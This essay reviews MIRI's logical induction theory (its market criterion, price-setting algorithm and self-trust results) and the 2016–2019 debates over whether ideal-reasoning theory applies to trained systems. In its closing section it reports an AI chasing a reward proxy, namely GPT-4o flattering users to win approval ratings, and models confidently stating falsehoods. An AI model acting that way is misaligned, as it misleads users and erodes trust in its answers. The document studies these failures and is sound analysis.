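A good reasoner should respect logical relations between claims it cannot yet check. Before a program has finished running, the reasoner's probabilities for "it will output an odd number" and "it will output an even number" should add up to at most 1. A good reasoner should also learn from frequencies. If the digits of pi it has seen are evenly spread, it should assign a probability of about 10% to some distant digit being a 7.

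*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, dealt with logical relations between sentences. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless list of sentence triples, and the reasoner's theory proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. On day n, an inductively coherent reasoner's probabilities for the nth triple add up to nearly 1. The error shrinks to zero as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long for the reasoner to have found. But inductive coherence doesn't require probabilities to match frequencies. A reasoner could give a digit a 91% probability of being 7 and a 1% probability of being each of the other nine digits, since these add up to 100%.

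*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, dealt with frequencies. Its predictor uses the results of small computations to forecast those of larger ones, which may take any length of time to arrive. Trusting whichever forecaster has the best record doesn't work. Suppose one sentence depends on whether a certain distant digit of pi is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. If the digit behind a thousand sentences turns out to be even, a forecaster that always answers "true" gets all thousand right from one lucky guess. Soares told the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers that a standard method of weighting forecasters fails in a case much like this. The paper's remedy was to score forecasters only on widely spaced, independent predictions.

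One reviewer was "not extremely impressed" by *Inductive Coherence*, and Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself. But he found it interesting that the simplest methods for handling logical relations and frequencies seemed incompatible. The method for logical relations came from attempts to combine logic with probability, while the method for frequencies came from machine learning, and neither helped with the other's task. By September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues had found a single condition that gives a reasoner both abilities.

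### The criterion

Their theory weakens the classical betting argument, which counts a reasoner as irrational if anyone who has computed more can take money from her. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The definition has four parts:

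- A *deductive process* is a program that publishes a finite list of proven sentences each day and never withdraws one.
- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence.
- A *trader* issues orders to buy and sell each day, based on all the prices up to and including that day's. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps. An *efficiently computable* trader works out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰, but not 2ⁿ.
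- A *plausible world* on day n is a way of marking all sentences true or false that agrees with the sentences proven so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's worth on a given day is its cash plus the value of its shares, calculated separately for each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if its worth, across all days and plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

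Valuing shares in every plausible world matters because some sentences are never proved or disproved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, spending 5 dollars in total. The deductive process then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true. The shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even if nobody can ever prove which sentence is true.

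The criterion forces a reasoner to learn frequencies. Suppose each sentence in a long series claims that some distant digit of pi is a 7. About 10% of the sentences are true, but the market prices them all at 30 cents. A trader sells one share in each of 100 sentences and takes in 30 dollars. About ten of the sentences turn out to be true, so the trader pays out about 10 dollars and keeps about 20. The most it could lose is 70 dollars, if every sentence were true. If the trader waits until the deductive process has settled each batch before selling another, and stakes only a small fraction of its money each time, its total risk stays within a fixed budget while its profits grow without limit. A market that stays at 30 cents is therefore not a logical inductor.

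At a price of 12 cents, the trader would still profit, but more slowly, making about 2 dollars a batch. If the price stayed below 10 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method can pick out digits that are more or less likely than average to be 7s. A trader could use such a method to profit from a flat price of 10 cents, so prices would have to reflect the method as well. Prices must also come to respect logical relations, since a trader can profit whenever the prices for a digit's ten possible values do not add up to 1 dollar.

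### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates the traders that might exploit it and chooses prices that leave them nothing to gain:

1. It lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each possible program with each polynomial. On day n it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows, and ignores it if it has not produced a valid strategy by then.
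2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars, and scales down its trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world. It does this separately for every whole number b.
3. It adds all these traders together into one large trader. Trader number k joins on day k, and its version with budget b counts with weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the large trader can never lose more than 2 dollars in total.
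4. Each day it searches for prices at which the large trader cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. Its gains over all time are then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ..., or 1 dollar.

If any efficient trader could make unlimited gains, the large trader would too, because it would receive a fixed share of those gains and the other traders' losses could not cancel them out. But step 4 limits the large trader's gains to 1 dollar, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

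Step 4 depends on the rule that orders vary continuously with prices. Suppose the large trader deals in only one sentence, buying when the price is 20 cents and selling when it is 80. Since its orders cannot jump, there must be some price in between at which it does neither. For many sentences at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous way of moving the points of a solid cube within the cube leaves at least one point in place. Each point is a list of prices, and moving it raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. At a point that stays in place, any sentence the trader buys already costs a full dollar and any it sells is priced at zero, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to such a point by trying one list of prices after another.

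A commenter on Yuan's post called the large trader a "super-bookie". The algorithm has no method of its own for judging a conjecture and relies entirely on the simulated traders. Its prices become reasonable because some trader on the list would profit if they weren't.

### Beliefs about computations and about itself

MIRI had most often said that it needed a way to form sensible beliefs about computations too long to run. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and each run takes far longer than the last. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to expect one of these three outputs from the nth run by day n, long before that run could finish. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones. The inductor's separate probabilities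 for 0, 1 and 2 also come to add up to 1, even while it cannot yet predict which is right.

Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in a series that an inductor gives a probability of about 80% when they come up, if the proportion that are true settles, it settles at 80%. But the proportion may never settle. In a series where one digit decides a thousand sentences, an inductor that correctly says 50% will look badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that good calibration alone does not show good judgement, because a reasoner can cheat by giving 80% to some sentences it is sure are true in order to raise the average.

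The inductor also learns what its own probabilities are. The sentence "on day n, the market will price this sentence below 80 cents" raises the same paradox as an agent's sentence about its own probability. Traders would buy at a price clearly below 80 cents and sell at one clearly above. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. Christiano and others had shown in 2013 that a reasoner can avoid the paradox if its knowledge of its own probabilities is somewhat imprecise, but their result was for an ideal reasoner that no computer can run. Garrabrant and colleagues obtained a similar result for a computable one.

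### Trust in its future self

The theorem on self-trust, which shows that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs, is the closest the theory comes to the problem of approving a successor. Suppose a logical inductor estimates how likely a sentence is, on the assumption that at some later date it will give that sentence a probability above 95%. In the long run, its estimate will be at least about 95%, even for sentences it currently considers unlikely.

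This trust has a sensible exception for the sentence "on that later day, I will give this sentence a probability below one half". If the later probability is one half or more, the sentence is false, so on that assumption the inductor gives it a probability near zero, however high that later probability is. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a slightly blurred threshold. If the inductor assumes only that its later probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly one half.

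The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox had seemed to call for this kind of intermediate trust. The operating system that acts only on proofs could not prove that every action its theory proves safe is safe. A logical inductor can believe that if it later considers an action 95% likely to be safe, the action is about 95% likely to be safe. But the theorem gives no bound on the error for any particular date, so an agent that wants to be 99.9999% sure of one rewrite cannot get that assurance from it.

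If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, a logical inductor over them comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a specified length, where any computable rule can specify the length. Yet its probability that the axioms are consistent never approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a philosopher who is confident about every particular computation but hesitates over the general question.

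### Other successors

The self-trust theorem covers only the inductor's own later prices. An agent that builds a successor on a new design needs to trust a different agent. Garrabrant and colleagues group their results under twelve headings, and none is about that kind of trust.

The logical induction theorem about learning what is provable implies that a logical inductor can learn to trust a reasoner far more powerful than itself, as Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan. Suppose another program judges an endless series of mathematical claims and accepts only provable ones. Each sentence of the form "if the program accepts claim n, then claim n is true" is then provable, and it is quick to write down however long the program takes to run. The inductor will therefore come to believe these sentences well before it can check them.

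A logical inductor learns to trust a program from its track record, as Christiano and one of the 2016 reviewers had expected capable reasoners to do anyway. This kind of trust requires a long series of similar claims, and it shows the inductor that the program's statements are reliable, not that its goals are acceptable. The inductor also needs the deductive process to settle some of those claims, but that process lists theorems, and theorems cannot settle how a new machine will behave in the physical world. The theory supported the view that a reasoner can learn whom to trust without a prior proof, so on this point it supported MIRI's critics as much as MIRI.

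### Impossible suppositions and old evidence

Soares had argued that counterfactual reasoning about deterministic programs requires a theory of logical uncertainty. A logical inductor can assign positive probability to an impossible sentence that nobody has yet refuted. One can then condition on a sentence B in the usual way. If B is consistent with the theory, this works well, and the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom.

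The counterfactuals that matter for decisions often have an impossible premise, such as "this program outputs cooperate" when it actually defects. Adding that premise to a logical inductor's theory produces a contradiction. Once the deductive process has published the contradiction, no plausible worlds remain in which to value a trader's shares, so no trader can exploit the market whatever its prices are. The logical induction criterion therefore permits any answer to such a counterfactual. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with how mathematicians reason. A mathematician can sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind that we now know do not exist. They call the question of whether logical inductors give such answers "interesting but unclear".

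Logical induction bears on the problem of old evidence, which is that in the standard account, evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift, physicists took it as strong support for the theory, although they had learned nothing new about Mercury. Some philosophers had hoped that dropping logical omniscience would solve the problem, because what the physicists learned was the logical fact that the theory implies the shift. Logical induction drops logical omniscience, but its inventors did not claim that this solves the problem.

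In 2016 Soares wrote that progress on logical uncertainty had already led to some interesting ideas in decision theory, all at a very early stage. Logical counterfactuals were still an open problem in 2019.

### What the algorithm cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more. The number of properties that follow from the single condition of being hard to exploit is good evidence that this condition captures something important, much as the betting argument supports ordinary probability theory. They acknowledge that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves the properties it has only in the limit.

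The five remaining properties concern impossible suppositions, old evidence, certainty about a general law after seeing all its instances, efficiency, and the ability to direct one's own thinking. No computable reasoner can both reach that certainty about general laws and be coherent in the limit, so the algorithm's failure there is not a design flaw. Its failures on the last two properties limit its usefulness more. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and it has no way to direct its computation to a particular question. An agent that has an hour to decide whether a plan is safe cannot make the algorithm spend the hour on that question.

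Mathematicians who discussed the theory under Yuan's post noticed this gap at once. David Corfield was especially interested in how mathematicians gain well-founded confidence in an unproved conjecture, and he thought that spotting analogies plays a large part. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replied that a logical inductor can use analogies. If matching statements in two lists of hard statements, about different kinds of mathematical object, are usually true or false together, the inductor will learn to give them similar probabilities. Michael Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as two neat lists that a program can write out quickly. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have some procedure for making creative leaps, an efficient trader could presumably use it, and the inductor would end up at least as accurate as the mathematicians. Even if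 this is true, it doesn't help anyone find the procedure.

### The objection about limiting behaviour

In the same 2016 review, an adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project criticised *Inductive Coherence* for what it left out about finite reasoners. The adviser argued that calibration might be enough for safety, but eventual success might not be. What the review calls a "bigger issue" was that the adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, not what it would do with ever more computing time. As an example of better research, the adviser mentioned work on Q-learning, a popular way of training systems through rewards that tends to overestimate how good situations are. Researchers had recently corrected this with double Q-learning, which also improved the performance of neural networks.

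Soares agreed that this was a good kind of research, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was again about whether safety requires a different way of building AI, and whether dedicated research could produce one. He meant a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules written by people, to deep learning. This reply explains MIRI's choice of work, but it doesn't show that we can learn anything about a system running today from results about the limit.

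Logical induction meets the adviser's demand for calibration better than the earlier paper did, but only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, such as zero for every sentence on day 23, still leaves a logical inductor. The definition therefore allows any beliefs on any particular day. Their specific algorithm is more constrained, but they do not offer useful bounds on how quickly its beliefs become good.

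This weakens the comparison with Claude Shannon's work on chess. His tree of moves determines the correct label for every position, but the criterion for logical inductors can't be used to judge a single probability or any finite record of them. It does suggest testing a system by looking for a simple betting strategy that keeps making money against its probabilities. The trader who sells shares at 30 cents would reveal a real bias within a few batches. But forecasters and statisticians already check for such biases, and they don't need the theory of logical induction to do so.

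### What happened to the agenda

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) no longer gives logical uncertainty its own heading. It divides alignment research into embedded world-models, decision theory, robust delegation, subsystem alignment and "other", and places logical uncertainty under embedded world-models, which covers how an agent can represent a large world that includes the agent itself. Logical uncertainty is one of four central examples under that heading, along with naturalized induction (how such an agent should learn), models with several levels of detail, and what an agent should do when it discovers that its basic concepts don't fit the world.

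MIRI's researchers also graded their progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). This table shows their predictions for each year in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |

These grades are the researchers' opinions of their own work, and each mostly reflects the year's most important results. Still, they offer a rough check on the claim that a theory of logical uncertainty would unblock other problems. In 2016 and 2017, progress on Vingean reflection was much better than MIRI expected. This fits the theorem on self-trust, though MIRI does not explain those grades. Progress on decision theory, which includes counterfactuals, did not speed up.

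After the new classification, MIRI still considered logical uncertainty unsolved and continued to work on it. Its researchers predicted "modest" progress on embedded world-models for 2018, up from the year before, and their examples of recent work included *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. But the problem was now narrower. Before 2016 they lacked even an impractical account of how a computable reasoner could have good beliefs about mathematics and about itself. Logical induction gave them one, and the remaining questions were mostly how to use such beliefs to make decisions and how to form good ones with limited time.

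The remaining questions proved hard. In 2025 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still trying to fit logical induction into their theory of trust between agents. That theory depends on how quickly an agent learns, and the 2016 theorems set no useful limit on how long learning takes.

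## Whether a theory of ideal reasoning applies to trained systems

MIRI never intended anyone to run the logical induction algorithm inside a working AI. By 2016 the most impressive AI systems were neural networks, whose designers write a training procedure instead of specifying how the system should reason. The procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until it does well on its training tasks. Unless MIRI could change how people build AI, its theory would have to help people understand systems that look nothing like a logical inductor. Many outsiders who examined the work doubted that it would, and a review organised by a funder in 2016 is the best record of their reasons.

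### The 2016 review

The funder was the Open Philanthropy Project, which recommends grants to the foundation Good Ventures. It found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it asked reviewers to assess five of what MIRI considered its best results from 2015 and 2016. It later published reviews of only three: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence*, and Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on layered reasoning in the logic HOL. Before the reviews, its programme officer Nick Beckstead sent an email that also listed an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy and a secret result that only two people would see.

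The counts of reviewers differ for the same reason. Soares mentions twelve, four of them Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outsiders. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, later described the eight as seven computer science professors and one graduate student. But Open Philanthropy's published collection contains only nine reviews, four by advisers and five by outsiders. The other three outsiders presumably read the results missing from it.

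Beckstead kept the quality of the papers separate from their relevance to AI safety. He asked the outside reviewers how novel, sound and difficult the results were, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited deductive ability. He asked the advisers whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, how much each paper helped to overcome it, and how promising the work looked compared with other safety research.

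He also asked Soares to predict the verdicts. The table shows the probabilities Soares gave to "bad", "meh" and "good", in that order.

| Paper | Outsiders | Advisers, on progress by MIRI's standards | Advisers, on importance for AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20%, 60%, 20% | 15%, 40%, 45% | 45%, 35%, 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35%, 57%, 8% | a little less favourable than for *Inductive Coherence* | similar to *Inductive Coherence* |
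| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25%, 65%, 10% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 55%, 30%, 15% |

Soares expected a lukewarm response from outsiders, and he thought "bad" was the most likely answer from advisers considering AI risk. He warned Beckstead that most advisers would not feel they really understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty.

### What the reviewers thought

Soares was too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Its one outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and an important milestone, and urged them to apply the method to a specific piece of software.

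*Inductive Coherence* did about as well as he expected. One outside reviewer, who was also working on how to make decisions with limited computing power, found that general problem very interesting but this approach to it unhelpful. Someone who has to act soon might run the procedure briefly and get a probability of 70%. She can't tell how close this is to the value the procedure would eventually settle on, and the reviewer suspected that no program could work it out. She also has no obvious way to start from what she already believes.

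The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the procedure gives sensible probabilities and earlier procedures do not. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms. If a method treats them as independent and gives each a probability of, say, 90%, the probability that they are all true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, which shrinks to zero. The procedure in *Inductive Coherence* can give a probability above zero to all the axioms being true.

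*Asymptotic Convergence* received the harshest reviews. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of its main result but suspected they could be repaired. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The same reviewer found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

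The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* agreed that an AI system with pathological reasoning could be extremely dangerous, but didn't think this was a likely way for a system to become unsafe. This adviser also expected researchers to learn more from a real system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position, although the rules already determine who would win with perfect play. If it rates one position as a certain win, it should give the same rating to any position from which it can move there. Researchers could study logical uncertainty by starting from a trained network instead of an ideal, measuring how well AlphaGo's estimates respect such relations and how this changes with more training or a longer search.

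The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* was more sympathetic to the topic, and called logical uncertainty "definitely an obstacle to theoretically principled approaches to machine learning". The adviser considered that a fairly good reason to work on it, since systems that people understand better are probably safer. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser also described a more specific way the work could help. A learning system often fails in new situations because none of the hypotheses it can represent is correct. Its designers could let it consider a vast range of hypotheses, such as every program up to some great length, so that a correct one is probably among them. The system would lack the computing power to search them all, so it would have to rely on shortcuts, and a theory of logical uncertainty might show how far to trust the results. But the adviser expected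 that even this range might omit the truth in some subtle way, and preferred to build systems that cope with being wrong.

Of the four reviews by advisers, only the one of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research. The other three ratings were "less promising than usual", "no special claim to relevance", or something between the two.

This is limited evidence about logical uncertainty as a research problem. The published reviews cover three papers, and Soares did not find either of the two on logical uncertainty compelling on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues had not yet published logical induction, which was a much stronger result. A better theorem would have addressed the complaints about difficulty and novelty, but not the objections of advisers who thought that reasoning was an unlikely source of danger or that real systems are better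 to study.

### Two grants

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records a $500,000 grant in August 2016, which Open Philanthropy recommended "despite strong reservations" about the research. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant in its history, with a strong chance of renewal. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus that the work would probably not be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant partly because MIRI had been early to explain the alignment problem and its research might improve.

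In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it had kept the first grant small because it was not convinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was better than others, and because it found the technical quality hard to judge. Logical induction helped with the second problem, because a machine learning researcher whom one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding had reviewed the theory very positively. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research overall, but became more confident that it had some real chance of being extremely valuable. By then it had also funded several other groups, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years.

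### Dewey's estimates

Between the first two grants, Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's agenda that included logical uncertainty. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal agents are unsatisfying, and that we should be very worried about any advanced AI system if we have no description of what it is doing that makes us confident in it. But he doubted that this research would provide such a description, and he put rough numbers on his doubts:

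- about 25% that the theory would apply to early advanced AI systems
- about 20% that it would significantly help people build aligned AI in time, if the theory reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research
- about 10% that it would significantly help once one takes other alignment research into account
- about 75% that other research, especially training AI systems to reason as people do, was more promising

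Dewey thought the 10% figure should guide decisions. It is lower than the 20% because a mature theory of ideal reasoning would contribute less if another method makes AI safe. The 75% is his confidence in a comparison between lines of research, not his probability that training on human reasoning would succeed. The 25% also includes the possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the systems of 2017. Dewey said much of his hope for the theory came from that possibility, so he must have thought the theory less likely to apply to the kind of neural networks people were already training.

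He had several reasons for the low figure. He knew of no one who had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest examples, AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, had not been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work. Any practical system would have to approximate the theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. One can describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that description may not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

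Dewey also saw the research's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He considered whether this was because MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He accepted that explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which had few advocates in philosophy, because the few philosophers he knew to have evaluated it seriously thought it was good. But the AI researchers who had looked closely at highly reliable agent design were mostly unimpressed, and they had generally described the papers accurately.

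The alternative he favoured drew heavily on Paul Christiano's ideas. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to be cautious and consult people in unfamiliar situations. If this worked, a very harmful decision could only result from a series of steps that people endorse. The system wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the right behaviour as lying inside a large crater of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user what to do, which would lead to it in time.

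Dewey also argued that if a lack of basic theory leaves people exposed to many unforeseen problems, some will probably show up early, in weaker systems, and researchers could then see that they needed the theory. He allowed that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. He also thought logical uncertainty might turn out to be necessary for reliability. He considered this unlikely, but it was one of the main ways he could see MIRI's theory becoming a prerequisite for his preferred approach.

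He still wanted the research to continue, because it was neglected and he thought a 10% chance of it being very useful justified some funding. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Soares's replies

In his reply to Dewey, Soares stressed that decisions made early in a design can be hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Programs that handle such text carelessly can run past the memory set aside for it, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares thought that a few choices of this kind that seem minor at the time could make an AI system extremely difficult to align.

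The example shows that early choices can do serious harm, but not that a deeper theory would have prevented this one. Storing the length was an obvious alternative, and programmers learned from experience how much trouble C's choice caused. Developers can also retrain an AI model from scratch, whereas changing how C stores text would break a huge amount of existing software.

Soares said AIXI lacked influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple explanations. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent, because machine learning researchers use it to justify and understand practical methods. For example, a common penalty on large weights in a network amounts to assuming in advance that the weights are probably small. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. This expectation is reasonable, because the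 Bayesian account of the penalty is useful even though no large network reasons in a perfectly Bayesian way. But logical induction has no comparably standard use in training networks.

Dewey's example of the network and Solomonoff's predictor suggests a weakness in Soares's earlier argument that heuristics approximating a faulty ideal will be faulty too. A network that approximates an ideal too loosely to share its virtues may not share its faults either. Soares accepted that there were "plenty of good reasons" to think the problems of self-reference might not need solving yet, but he denied that the use of heuristics was one of them.

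### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

In September 2018 the researcher Richard Ngo tried to identify the assumption behind these disagreements, and called it "realism about rationality". Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation and prove things about. Ngo thought it was more like evolutionary fitness, since human brains and neural networks are both messy. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula that calculates it from an organism's traits, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment.

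Ngo's list of realist ideas includes one directly about logical uncertainty, the belief that a given body of evidence justifies one objectively correct degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Logical induction doesn't support this belief in general, because its criterion allows a reasoner to believe anything at all on any particular day. The belief is tempting because of cases like the digits of pi, where 10% seems to be the right confidence that a distant digit is, say, 7.

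Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's agenda, replied that he was not a realist in Ngo's sense. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that biologists had still needed to invent the theory of evolution. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that even a real insight might be too imprecise to build on. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, arranges his case as three premises:

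1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Advanced AI systems are at least two levels above the theories MIRI works on.
3. MIRI's theories will always be imprecise.

A search engine illustrates what Shah meant by levels. It depends on software, which depends on logic gates, but its engineers never have to think about the gates, because gates behave almost exactly as described. A theory that is only roughly right can help with what it directly describes, but errors accumulate when people build further theories on top of it. Shah thought MIRI's theory would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce safe advanced AI. He said he held these views with weak confidence.

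Others in the discussion pointed out that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because designers allow for failures at the level above. Theories of management are imprecise, yet advice based on them seems to make companies more productive. Demski added that a convincing argument for safety can rest on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, without a precise model of the whole system. Shah replied that those assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory would not justify much confidence in them.

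By the end of their discussion, Demski and Shah had traced much of their disagreement to the prospects for aligning AI without the theory. Both doubted that it would be ready in time to affect real systems. Demski worked on it anyway because he was so pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah thought that direct work on machine learning had a decent chance. Their disagreement is close to Dewey's comparison between lines of research, and can't be resolved by working out the nature of rationality.

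Ngo later came to think the real question was how much we can learn about the systems people will build by studying the limit of perfect intelligence. He suggested that perfect rationality may not make sense as a concept, just as an organism with unlimited fitness may not. He put logical induction among the theories that study this limit. Demski partly agreed, but said its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded, by describing how a reasoner improves rather than an ideal it should match. Both descriptions are fair, since logical inductors are computable but their guarantees concern only the long run. Ngo has since written that he changed his mind dramatically and now holds something very close to the realism he had criticised.

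### Four ways theory might reach practice

Supporters and critics of the research often had different uses for it in mind. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguished four:

- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches us something relevant to AI safety, but it need not be more valuable than other research.
- *Deconfusion*: it makes researchers less confused about reasoning and agency, which helps them align AI even if it never produces a precise theory.
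- *Precise specification*: it produces a theory precise enough for people to build at least one advanced AI system that they understand from the ground up.
- *Prediction*: it produces a theory precise enough to predict roughly what any AI system will do, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

People who argue for this research on any ground except incidental utility also claim that there is no hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without it. Rice and Manheim found that MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion, and that Demski had also said he expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up one day. They found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though the independent researcher John Wentworth did. Applying the theory to an arbitrary trained network would require prediction, and Rice and Manheim thought some critics, including Dewey, seemed to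 assume that this was MIRI's aim.

Their classification shows which uses of the theory each objection affects. Dewey's doubt that the theory would describe early advanced AI is a serious problem for prediction. It is less of a problem for precise specification, because someone who builds a new kind of system can choose one that fits the theory, provided that others don't build advanced AI by another method first. It hardly affects deconfusion, where Shah's argument about imprecise theories is more relevant. Ngo also objected that research on machine learning or human psychology might clear up the same confusions sooner.

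Rice and Manheim also wrote the whole case as a logical formula, in which the research is promising if AI safety matters, research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the last three uses is achievable. The case therefore depends heavily on how well the alternatives do. Someone who expected ordinary machine learning research to make AI safe would have little reason to prioritize logical induction, even if it were a complete success as mathematics.

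### The record of learning from human feedback

Developers have since tried much of what Dewey recommended. They train a language model to predict mostly human-written text. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the model further to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This method turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions and usually refuse to help with serious harm, and it required no theory of ideal reasoning.

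But this is only partly the method Dewey described. His argument for safety depended on people approving of the system's reasoning, whereas people mostly rate its answers. Developers now also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, regardless of the reasoning used. A harmful decision can therefore come from steps that nobody has endorsed.

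Human feedback has also caused failures. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Other familiar faults persisted, and in 2026 the released Claude Opus 4.8 still scored well below perfect on the audit by Chen and colleagues.

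MIRI had foreseen failures like GPT-4o's, in which a system pursues a measure that diverges from the intended goal. User approval is such a measure, since people tend to like flattery as well as helpful answers. But OpenAI traced the problem to its choice of rewards and dealt with it by restoring the earlier version. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment likewise reduced all ten faults by proposing training methods and keeping those that scored well.

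A failure that involves uncertainty itself would better test whether a theory of logical uncertainty is missing. One such failure is that language models often state falsehoods with confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that this happens partly because the usual tests reward guessing, since a guess may earn a point and "I don't know" never does. They proposed deducting points for wrong answers. This encourages caution whether the model lacks a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, or has not worked out the answer to a long calculation. The second kind of uncertainty is logical, but developers can score answers the same way in both cases, using ordinary probability theory.

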